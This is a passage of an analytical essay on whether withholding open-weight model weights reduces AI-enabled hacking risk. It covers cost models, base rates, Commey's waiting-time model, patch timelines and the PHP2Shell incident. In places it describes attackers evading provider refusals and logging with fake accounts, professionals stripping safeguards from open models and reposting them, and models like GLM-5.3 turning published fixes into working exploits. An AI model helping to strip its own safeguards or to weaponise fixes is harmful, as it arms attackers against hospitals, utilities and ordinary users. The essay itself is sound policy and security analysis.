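It is also doubtful that the theft counts as damage to critical infrastructure. Other companies helped freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion, which leaves almost $3.5 billion missing, or about seven times the threshold. But Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, and withdrawals of the main currencies resumed within about two days. It would be hard to argue that the theft had a debilitating effect on California's economy or public safety.

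### What a private model changes for criminals

Soon after GLM-5.2's release in June, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that it was more dangerous than Mythos, even though Mythos was more capable. He says that criminals who used the best closed models had to keep creating fake accounts and finding ways around refusals. Even when they succeeded, the provider kept logs that could later expose their methods, goals and targets. He thinks this risk had held many of them back.

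A downloaded model removes this obstacle. Saxe considers it trivial to train GLM-5.2 to accept any request, and says that eight H200 data-center chips in a warehouse are enough to run it. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords, so that buyers would not need their own hardware. One person could then manage a team of hacking agents, look for zero-days in secret, or keep up long fraudulent relationships with many victims at once.

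Monitoring did not deter everyone, as the 832 banned accounts and the espionage campaign show. A reader of Saxe's essay asked why criminals had not adopted the earlier DeepSeek V4 models in large numbers, and suggested that large models are hard to run and that outside hosting companies may monitor their customers. An underground hosting market would solve both problems, but there is little public evidence of one yet.

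Saxe predicted that attackers would probably automate their work in earnest before the end of 2026. Google's findings and the attack on the British schools suggest that he was right about automation. His central claim was that attackers would use private models, but nobody knows whether the attackers in those cases did.

His argument also affects how to interpret the whole record. A company that hosts a model can see misuse and report it, but nobody sees what a criminal does with a model on their own computer. Hosting companies' reports will therefore cover a lot of misuse of closed models and almost none of open ones, even if criminals use both equally.

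### The predictions of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that similar capabilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted a flood of zero-days and wrote that "it would be chaos". Lambert later collected all three as examples of how people had talked about the risk.

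He had taken the other side in April, when he argued in his Interconnects essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that few people could afford to run such a model. He guessed that it would need about 100 H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to treat his numbers as fact. He accepted that hacking might turn out to be a reason not to release some open models.

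The cost estimate has not proved accurate for open models. GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and it has the same number of active parameters as GLM-5.2, which Saxe says runs on eight chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, eight chips cost $576 a day.

In early October Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared, and that more than a month later little had visibly changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a step change.

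Later that month a wave of critical software flaws came to light, including PHP2Shell, followed by the Binance theft. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works at great expense. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability. He still saw a difference between technology companies working hard to keep their users safe and public infrastructure failing, which had not happened.

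Lambert was right about what had happened by the end of October, but his conclusion about April doesn't follow. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and selected defenders used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If Mythos's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the model before defenders had fixed any of those vulnerabilities. The calm after GLM-5.3's release may be partly due to the decision to withhold Mythos.

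Wiblin's prediction has not been fully tested either, because GLM-5.3 was worse at carrying out whole attacks than at writing exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests, has been available to download only since November. Anthropic's warning is harder to judge because it did not specify when the harm would occur or how large it would be. Mowshowitz's "chaos" is the closest to what happened in October, although Lambert notes that it has mostly affected people who run large digital products.

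The acceleration Lambert describes could also include more attacks that meet SB 1047's definition of critical harm. For example, attacks like the one on Change Healthcare could go from one every three years to one a year, and each could still qualify.

### What 14 weeks without a catastrophe can show

Three attacks crossed the bar in the nine years before 2026. If such attacks arrive at random, it is possible to work out how likely 14 weeks without one would be at different rates:

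| Attacks that cross the bar | Chance of none in 14 weeks |
|---|---|
| One every three years, as before | 91% |
| One a year | 76% |
| Three a year | 45% |
| Ten a year | 7% |

The absence of a catastrophe is therefore good evidence that there are not ten such attacks a year, but it does little to show whether the old rate has tripled.

WannaCry appeared four weeks after the EternalBlue exploit leaked, and NotPetya appeared within 11 weeks. GLM-5.3 has now been public for longer than either attack took to appear. This counts against the most alarming forecasts, in which a published model leads to a global worm almost at once. But EternalBlue was a finished exploit that attackers could use immediately, whereas a model only helps them make one.

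Other operations take longer. The hackers who cut Ukraine's power in 2015 had spent more than six months inside the companies' networks, and the Binance theft took about five months from the first infected laptop. An attacker who started the day Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights and took about as long would not be ready until early 2027. AI might shorten the preparation, but criminals also need time to learn to use a new model well.

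Reports also lag behind attacks. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it two months later. Bitdefender published its account of the school attack about seven weeks after the commands it analyzed were run. If AI played a decisive part in an attack in November 2026, the public might well not know about it yet.

Half a billion dollars of damage to hospitals or power companies would be hard to hide, so it is fairly safe to conclude that no such attack has happened unnoticed. Access to a network is much easier to hide. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt services in a future conflict. If a state used an open model to gain more access of this kind, there might be no visible harm until it decided to use that access.

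That possibility weakens an argument in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expects criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks society can see the damage and respond. He contrasts these criminals with an adversary that hides its strength until it is ready for a decisive strike. The contrast holds for ransomware gangs, which have to reveal themselves to get paid, but not for a state waiting for a war.

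Even researchers who take the danger seriously treat the worst case as a future event. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) made nine testable predictions in October about how the first major attack using AI might happen, covering biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. Proof that an open model contributed to an attack may have to come from the attackers' computers, where police could find the weights and records of what the model did. Police usually get those computers only after an arrest, which can take years and may never happen if the attackers work for a state.

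## Whom would withholding the weights delay?

Withholding a model's weights delays attackers who have no other way to get a comparable model. Major states have several other ways, organized criminals have some, and unskilled opportunists have the fewest. For all of them, the delay ends when somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, somebody else had published a model that was as good at writing exploits. Withholding therefore does little good unless a model is clearly better at hacking than anything the public can download.

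### Added risk compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds, and Kapoor and colleagues allow it to be measured against several baselines, including closed models and older technology such as web search. The estimate can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose a gang wants an exploit for the valve software that 300 water utilities use. If it has only public hacking tools, a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 adds a great deal. If it already runs GLM-5.2, the new model adds less. If it has an account on a stronger hosted model and can get past its filters, GLM-5.3 may add only privacy.

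Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, so any comparison with an open release has to check how well the host's safeguards work. In 2024, they judged the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection to be low, and pointed out that attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes, and Metasploit, a framework for testing break-ins. Neither tool can read a patch and write a new exploit for the flaw it fixes within hours, so their judgment doesn't carry over to GLM-5.3.

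An open model should be compared with models the attacker can use. Mythos Preview existed in April 2026, but only selected defenders had it, so a criminal could not have used it instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) does not make this distinction clear. It recommends the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard checks for models that match them, and lighter checks for models well behind. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, and this scale suits a company whose models usually trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 would not have received the most intensive checks, although it was far better at writing exploits than any model the public could download before it.

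### States, organized criminals and opportunists

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind before they test a model. His profile covers technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Sorting attackers by their other routes to the same capability gives a rougher division:

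| Attacker | Other routes | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| State with leading AI companies | Its own companies' models, theft, skilled staff | At once, or within months |
| Other hostile states | Foreign open models, theft, hosted accounts under false names | Usually months |
| Organized criminals | Hosted accounts under false names, older open models, exploits bought from others | At once for ordinary break-ins, months for the best exploit writing |
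| Opportunists | Hosted models they can mislead, open models that someone else has modified | At once for simple break-ins, otherwise when someone publishes a better model |

Withholding weights might not delay a state at all if it can get them from its own companies, and China is the clearest case. Remler (2026) notes in *Red Lines* that Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work, and that rules on generative AI give the authorities access to model parameters. Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 from the public, but probably not from the Chinese government. An American company that withholds its weights can delay China, but only until Chinese developers catch up or somebody steals a copy.

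Russia, Iran and North Korea have no AI companies at the frontier, and Remler expects their hackers to benefit from open releases. But these states already have trained hackers. The hackers who cut Ukraine's power in 2015 did it without a language model, so withholding one limits the speed and scale of such states' attacks more than their basic ability to carry them out.

Criminals have already used open models for serious break-ins. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, writes that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker apparently did not use GLM-5.3, a stronger model that was also open by then, so withholding it would probably not have prevented the breaches.

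Someone who has the weights may still be unable to run them. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for Kimi K3. A gang can rent that many, but a teenager can't run the model at home on a gaming computer.

Even opportunists have some substitutes for a withheld model. The hacker who used two hosted models to break into at least 14 companies was careless enough to edit his resume, with his full name on it, on a server he was using for attacks. Uren says he often gave only vague instructions, and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected the data. Uren thinks the same man could now do this with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally. Withholding a stronger model, then, would hardly have delayed his ordinary hacking, though it would have kept him from attacking better-defended targets.

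The groups also help one another. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it, so ordinary users only have to download it. Because running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise, they expect the direct danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, but those attackers could sell access to everyone else.

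### How much does publication add for each group?

Commey treats the problem as one of waiting times. While a developer withholds its model, each group looks for a substitute, meaning another model good enough for its task. A model good enough to find vulnerabilities might not be good enough to run a whole attack.

Each group finds substitutes at a rate λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, about 1.43 years. A group's rates for separate routes add up to its total rate. If an attacker's rate were 0.40 for a rival's release, 0.30 for theft and 0.25 for a hosted account under a false name, the total would be 0.95.

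The model assumes that the rate stays constant. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), and the chance that it has one is 1 − e^(−λt). If the developer publishes the weights, the group has the capability for certain. So if the capability's usefulness to the group is q, publication adds:

q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q × e^(−λt)

With usefulness set to 1 for everyone, the results are:

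| Group | Rate | Added at 6 months | Added at 1 year | Added at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | about 0 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

After a year, publication has helped defenders more than it has helped sophisticated attackers, who are more likely to have found another model anyway. Commey stresses that this is not enough to settle whether to publish, though it seems to favor publishing.

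Opportunists, who are also attackers, gain the most. At one year, the two attacking groups together gain about 1.39, while defenders gain 0.50. If the groups were weighted equally, a unit of capability would have to prevent almost 2.8 times as much harm in defenders' hands as it caused in attackers' hands to break even. Commey's full comparison weights each group separately and adds a penalty for irreversible losses.

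The capability may also be more useful to one side than the other. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. After a year, publication then adds more for the attackers (0.68) than for the defenders (0.61), which reverses the order.

The rates are assumptions. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, but that lag is based on release dates, and a particular gang or hospital may take longer to get a model working.

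Commey also treats each group's search as independent, which fits theft better than a rival's open release. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, every group could download it on the same day, including opportunists. Suppose an equally capable open model arrives after five months on average. Every group that can run it then has a rate of at least 2.4 a year, and publication would add at most 0.55 for any such group after three months and 0.09 after a year. If open releases are frequent, nearly all the benefit of withholding therefore comes in the first few months, even against opportunists.

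Commey separately considers a state that already has an equally good model. Withholding the weights doesn't change what that state can do, so the decision depends on how publication affects everyone else. Suppose that each year publication would save defenders $200 million, bring other users $20 million, and add $120 million in opportunistic crime, for a net gain of $100 million. But publication might also cause an irreversible one-time loss. Commey's model discounts the future by 35% a year, so a one-time loss of $300 million counts the same as losing $105 million a year, and withholding is slightly better. If the loss were $250 million, publishing would be better.

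### Which policy comes out best?

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and how productively defenders use the model.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open release | Publishes the weights with refusals trained in | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model early, then publishes the weights | 31.3% |
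| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and offers hosted or gated use | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted release | Publishes the weights with few safeguards | 6.8% |

Commey chose a range for each input and spread the settings across those ranges, without evidence that the real world is equally likely to be anywhere in them. The 43.6% share is therefore not the probability that safeguarded release is the right choice for a real model. With wider ranges, controlled access won in 32.3% of settings, almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, controlled access won in only 7.7%.

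Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the settings where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% of those where it was in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers had a smaller effect, reducing the share of settings where controlled access was best from 25.3% to 12.9%. So the common argument that states will get the capability anyway matters less in this model than how much damage opportunists would do. Commey lists that damage among six quantities that nobody has measured.

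The model also counts benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, which a decision based on hacking alone would exclude. Controlled access won in 31.5% of settings when Commey scaled these benefits to the lowest quarter of their range, compared with 6.5% in the highest quarter. Even the lowest quarter kept at least 40% of the assumed benefits of openness. A hacking-only version of the model would therefore favor withholding more often than the headline figures suggest.

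### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI applied this kind of reasoning to its own open model, gpt-oss. It imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build an equally good one. Such an attacker therefore has a lot to gain if the weights are published.

OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to hack, but it still did worse than the closed model o3. After the training, its scores on professional-level hacking challenges were only slightly higher, within the margin of error. Neither model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably be detected doing so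 on a live network.

OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk was small and published gpt-oss's weights. For biology, it compared gpt-oss with other open models to see what the release would add. For hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, because it considered even o3 well below its "High" level of danger. The hacking side of the decision therefore depended mostly on gpt-oss being weak at hacking, regardless of what else attackers had. A developer with a model like GLM-5.3 could not use that argument and would have to show that attackers already had something as good.

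OpenAI also warned about relying on such comparisons. It wrote that a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single release standing out, and that developers should therefore consider absolute risk too.

### When each release is compared only with the last

Suppose every developer may publish a model if it raises the expected damage from hacking by less than 10%, and ten developers each publish one that raises it by 8%. The increases compound, so expected damage more than doubles (1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16), even though every developer kept to the limit and none is responsible for the total.

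The open models of 2026 improved in larger steps, and GLM-5.3's lead over earlier ones on ExploitBench was big enough for such a comparison to flag it. But a developer that published another model at GLM-5.3's level today could truthfully say that the new model added almost nothing, and the next developer could compare its own model with both.

Developers also have a reason to choose a comparison that favors their own release policy. Commey observes that an open release can win a company users, establish its technology as a standard and undercut a competitor's product, while other people bear the harm from misuse. Closed developers have the opposite incentive, because withholding the weights protects their subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer.

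Tse and colleagues accept that small increases in risk can compound, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend should change their thresholds. This is sensible, but it leaves each company to decide when the total risk has become too large. Remler goes further and argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do. He thinks measuring only how far they trail American ones leads to complacency when the gap grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

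An absolute standard is the right way to judge how much danger hospitals and utilities face, but a poor way to decide on a single release if attackers already have an equivalent model. A developer that withheld a model with the same abilities as GLM-5.3 today would protect almost nobody, however dangerous those abilities are.

A legislature can avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to compare new models with the open models available on a set date, so that they could not use one later release to justify another. SB 1047 did part of this by barring developers from citing another covered model as the public source of dangerous information. A fixed date would work only if the law covered most of the developers that publish strong models, and the leading ones are now in China.

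### Do Chinese releases make withholding pointless?

Uren argued in June 2026 that open models had already made the debate about Mythos moot. He pointed to an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, was competitive with closed models released one to two months before it on structured security tasks. He wrote that everyday hacking no longer required the best models. He wanted governments to prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to focus on securing government and private systems instead of mandating strong guardrails or banning exports.

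Uren was right about the direction, as GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits two months later. But he acknowledged that Kimi K2.5 was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which is the ability at issue here. In June the best open models were still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so publishing its weights then would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The debate was moot for simple break-ins into poorly defended companies, but not for advanced exploits.

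The first open release at a new level of hacking ability matters much more than those that follow. It extends that ability from a developer's approved customers to everyone who can run the weights, while a second model of the same quality mainly gives people a choice. By keeping Mythos Preview's weights private, Anthropic delayed public access to this level of ability by nearly five months. Nobody knows how much extra damage publication in April would have caused. If it was $100 million a month, the delay prevented almost $500 million, roughly SB 1047's threshold. If it was $5 million a month, the delay prevented less than $25 million.

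A developer that withheld the weights of a model like Mythos Preview today would gain almost no delay. OpenAI can still gain some delay by withholding GPT-6.2 Astra's weights, because Kimi K3.1 Pro trails that model on AISI's hardest simulated network.

Chinese developers may not keep publishing weights at the same pace. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, withholding American weights would delay attackers for longer.

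The pace may also depend on American companies. According to the committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers and reproduce their abilities. This is harder with a model that only vetted organizations can use, so gated access might slow the arrival of substitutes. It can't have slowed Z.ai much, given how soon GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview at exploit writing.

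On 20 November 2026, two Republican US House committee chairs, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They cited GLM-5.3's exploit writing and concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

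Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. In July, Senator Tom Cotton had asked for a ban covering federal agencies and contractors because he feared hidden backdoors in the models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

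Such a ban might protect contractors from backdoors and dependence on a Chinese supplier. It would not delay attackers, because criminals and foreign spies do not follow federal contracting rules and can still download the weights. It could weaken defense a little if contractors had been using GLM-5.3 to check their software and had no equally good replacement.

The chairs also want the United States to build competitive open models. An American model about as good at hacking as the best Chinese ones would give attackers little new ability. If it were clearly better, it would be the first open release at its level, and its developer would have to decide whether the benefits to American users justified giving the same ability to every attacker who could run it.

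## Can patching keep pace with AI-found vulnerabilities?

Patching can roughly keep pace in products such as web browsers, which update automatically and whose makers often write fixes within days. It cannot keep pace in much of the equipment that hospitals, power companies and waterworks use, because that equipment may wait months or years for an update. AI has sped up finding flaws, writing fixes and writing exploits, but it has done much less to speed up installation. GLM-5.3 has turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

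### From discovery to installation

Discovery has sped up the most. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, according to Anthropic. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mythos Preview then found 271 more, and Mozilla fixed them all in Firefox 150, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Project Glasswing's total of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities counts only discoveries, and finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has confirmed and fixed it and users have installed the fix. To illustrate with invented percentages, if makers confirmed 80% of 10,000 flaws and fixed 60% of those, and users installed 70% of the fixes, about 3,400 flaws would be fixed on users' machines.

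Confirmation means sorting real flaws from false leads. CyberGym's researchers found nine zero-days among 759 crashes. Only 35 of those crashes still occurred in the latest version of the software, according to *GLM-5.3*. If an engineer needed two hours to check each crash, checking all 759 would take 1,518 hours, or about 169 hours per zero-day. Automatically rerunning the crashes on the latest version first would leave the engineer 35 to check, or about eight hours of work per zero-day.

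A good report also makes a flaw faster to confirm. Opus 4.6's reports included suggested repairs and test cases that reproduced each flaw, and Mozilla had some fixes in place within hours, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from about 30 a month. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings, without Mozilla's paid engineers or close relationship with Anthropic, could not handle a fourteenfold increase.

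The finder and the maker usually keep a flaw secret between its report and the release of the patch, under an agreement called an embargo. AI has made embargoes more fragile. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, reports that a developer's AI agents found an exploit once he told them roughly what the flaw was about, well before the public patch. An attacker who heard a rumor of a flaw used to need weeks to find it. If an agent can now do that search quickly, a careless remark in a chat room may help an attacker almost as much as the full report.

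When a fix is released depends on the software maker's schedule. Xiao and colleagues found that Firefox fixes were released to users a median of 19 days after they were published in Mozilla's source code. Mozilla has since begun releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft still releases most Windows fixes once a month, with exceptions for the most urgent.

Installing the patch adds time. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast, because organizations typically take many weeks or months to deal with a vulnerability. AI can help test an update, but an administrator still has to find a time when the machine can be offline.

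### How a fix shows attackers where to look

If the water utilities' supplier fixes its login page by adding a line that rejects an empty password, anyone who compares the old and new versions can guess that an empty password used to work. Most real flaws are much harder to exploit, but the comparison still saves the attacker from searching the rest of the program.

Open-source software can give the attacker a head start, because the repaired code may be public before the update is. Mozilla tries to disguise its security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report. This works less well now that AI can search hundreds of changes for the important one, which a person once had to do.

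Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview worked out how to trigger 14 of the flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes, and turned eight into working exploits in about 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour, while Firefox users would have waited 18 days for the version that fixed that flaw. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits. Like ExploitBench, this test left out the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would still have to escape.

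The same study covered 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft does not publish that code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and built eight complete exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. These exploits give full control of a computer to an intruder who can already run programs on it. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, yet Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. Administrators who use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore leave the wrong machines unpatched.

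Criminals had no access to Mythos Preview, but by October they could download GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 built web pages that stole files from Firefox users. The team tested six Firefox versions, which between them were current from 17 September to 26 October. For each version, GLM-5.3 could use only what was public on its release date. It succeeded against all six, at about $1,000 in computing per version. Each attack had a 48-hour limit, and the fastest took 12 hours.

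This was a harder test than Anthropic's because the attack had to work against the whole browser. GLM-5.3 also chose the flaws itself. In one attempt, the browser's protections stopped its first exploit, so the model diagnosed the failure and added stages until the attack needed only a single visit to the page.

The six successes are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw that had a published fix with the same undisclosed flaw. Epoch AI reported the undisclosed flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so this approach may now fail. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic offline copy of the situation and running preliminary tests. A real attacker could avoid some of that expense by working online against the current browser, but a beginner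 might waste money in other ways.

Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on them too. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. The experiment does show that Mozilla's old practice of publishing a fix weeks before shipping it is no longer safe. Mozilla can shorten the gap, or keep each fix private until it is ready to ship, without asking any AI developer to withhold weights.

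### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs on the servers of about 70% of websites whose server language is known, including Wikipedia and WordPress blogs. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technology helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, are in the way PHP handles sessions and fatal errors, and they affect every version since 5.4, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). An attacker could use them to run their own code on a server without logging in. The security company Wiz thinks the flaws survived so long because exploiting them took complex technical work, which AI helped the researchers do.

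The PHP team planned to release its fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October and keep the details secret until then, but attackers learned of the flaws earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from several companies that observed the attacks. Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers, and one of them recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the fix. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first attempt on another set of decoys to about 16 hours before the fix. From about 02:00 UTC on release day, Amazon saw several different exploits, apparently from several groups.

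PHP's emergency updates came out on schedule, and governments and companies worldwide took websites offline to install them. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this downtime was a precaution and does not mean the sites had been hacked. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that some operators first had to find out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. Others had almost nothing to do, because a hosting company can patch thousands of customers' sites at once. DreamHost reported the next day that it had updated its whole network.

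The PHP team's fixes covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers run older versions. Their owners had to find an unofficial fix or upgrade to a newer version, and upgrading can break older websites.

Attackers tried to exploit the flaws quickly but took longer to succeed. Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that attempts soon ran into the millions, but Wiz saw only a limited number in its own data. Each attempt is only a request to a server, and one person with a script can send a great many, so the totals are a poor measure of damage. The first public confirmation of a successful attack came around 24 October, three days after the fix, from a decoy server running PHP 8.4.26, the version just before the fixed one.

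Soon afterwards, on 25 October, the security company Dream found traces of what looked like a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in a US government-affiliated network. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit against the servers' operating system. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), which apparently describes the same campaign, reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from asking a chatbot for advice to handing over the whole operation, so the case does not show that the attackers needed an open-weight model.

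The feared wave of break-ins had still not arrived by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. Fast patching may explain some of the lack of break-ins, but many servers still ran outdated versions, and they were not broken into in large numbers either. The exploit's unreliability is a better explanation. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist who appears on the YouTube channel Computerphile, explains that the attack has to hit the same slot in a server's memory twice. That works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing which slot comes next.

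The industry was therefore partly lucky, but the shutdowns were still reasonable. On 21 October nobody could be sure how reliable the attackers' exploits would become, and some of Wiz's partners had private versions that worked against a variety of targets. An equally widespread flaw that was easier to exploit would have been far more dangerous during the four days between the first known attempt and the fix.

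OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The attempt on 17 October is consistent with this, because the researchers had already reported the flaws. But finding them first helped defenders less than it should have, because word of them leaked before the patch was ready. A private report now has to stay private for much less time to be useful, and the maker has to be ready to release a patch at short notice if it leaks.

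PHP2Shell was the most prominent of that month's emergencies. Scribner writes that security professionals called the period "Black October" because of the number of incidents, which included disruption at developer platforms, leaks of public school data and break-ins at public companies. Many organizations still avoided serious harm. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that another PHP flaw could let attackers run code and that no emergency patch was planned.

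### Will the flaws run out?

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks patching will keep pace. He calls the browser's defects "finite" and says defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expensive work on finding a single flaw, while Mozilla had to worry about all of them. If a model can find every flaw that a person can, discovery becomes cheap for everybody and attackers lose that advantage. Mozilla also says that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found, which suggests that stronger models will not keep uncovering new classes of flaw.

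In November 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla had fixed 423 security bugs in April alone. The 81 could be old flaws Mythos Preview had missed, or mistakes in code Mozilla had added since. Either way, one thorough search with April's best model did not keep Firefox free of unknown vulnerabilities.

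Programmers keep adding flaws while others remove them, so the number can fall a long way without reaching zero. Suppose a program has 500 flaws that current models can find. Each month its maker fixes 40% of the flaws present, and new code adds 20. After one month 320 remain, after two months 212, and after a year about 51. The number then stays near 50, because the maker fixes about 20 a month and adds 20. In general it settles at:

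new flaws per month ÷ share fixed per month

If AI doubled the amount of new code without making it any safer, the number of flaws would settle at 100. If the maker also had a model check new code before release, and the model caught three quarters of the mistakes, the number would settle at 25. Holley could therefore be right that Firefox will become much safer, even though its flaws never run out.

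Makers can also reduce the number of flaws by changing how they write software. Both PHP2Shell flaws are "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. Newer programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to such languages, which they consider a more durable solution than patching ever faster. But rewriting old software takes years and can introduce new mistakes.

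None of this helps where nobody fixes the flaws, as when a manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting a product. The share fixed per month is then zero, and every flaw found stays open permanently.

### Equipment that waits for years

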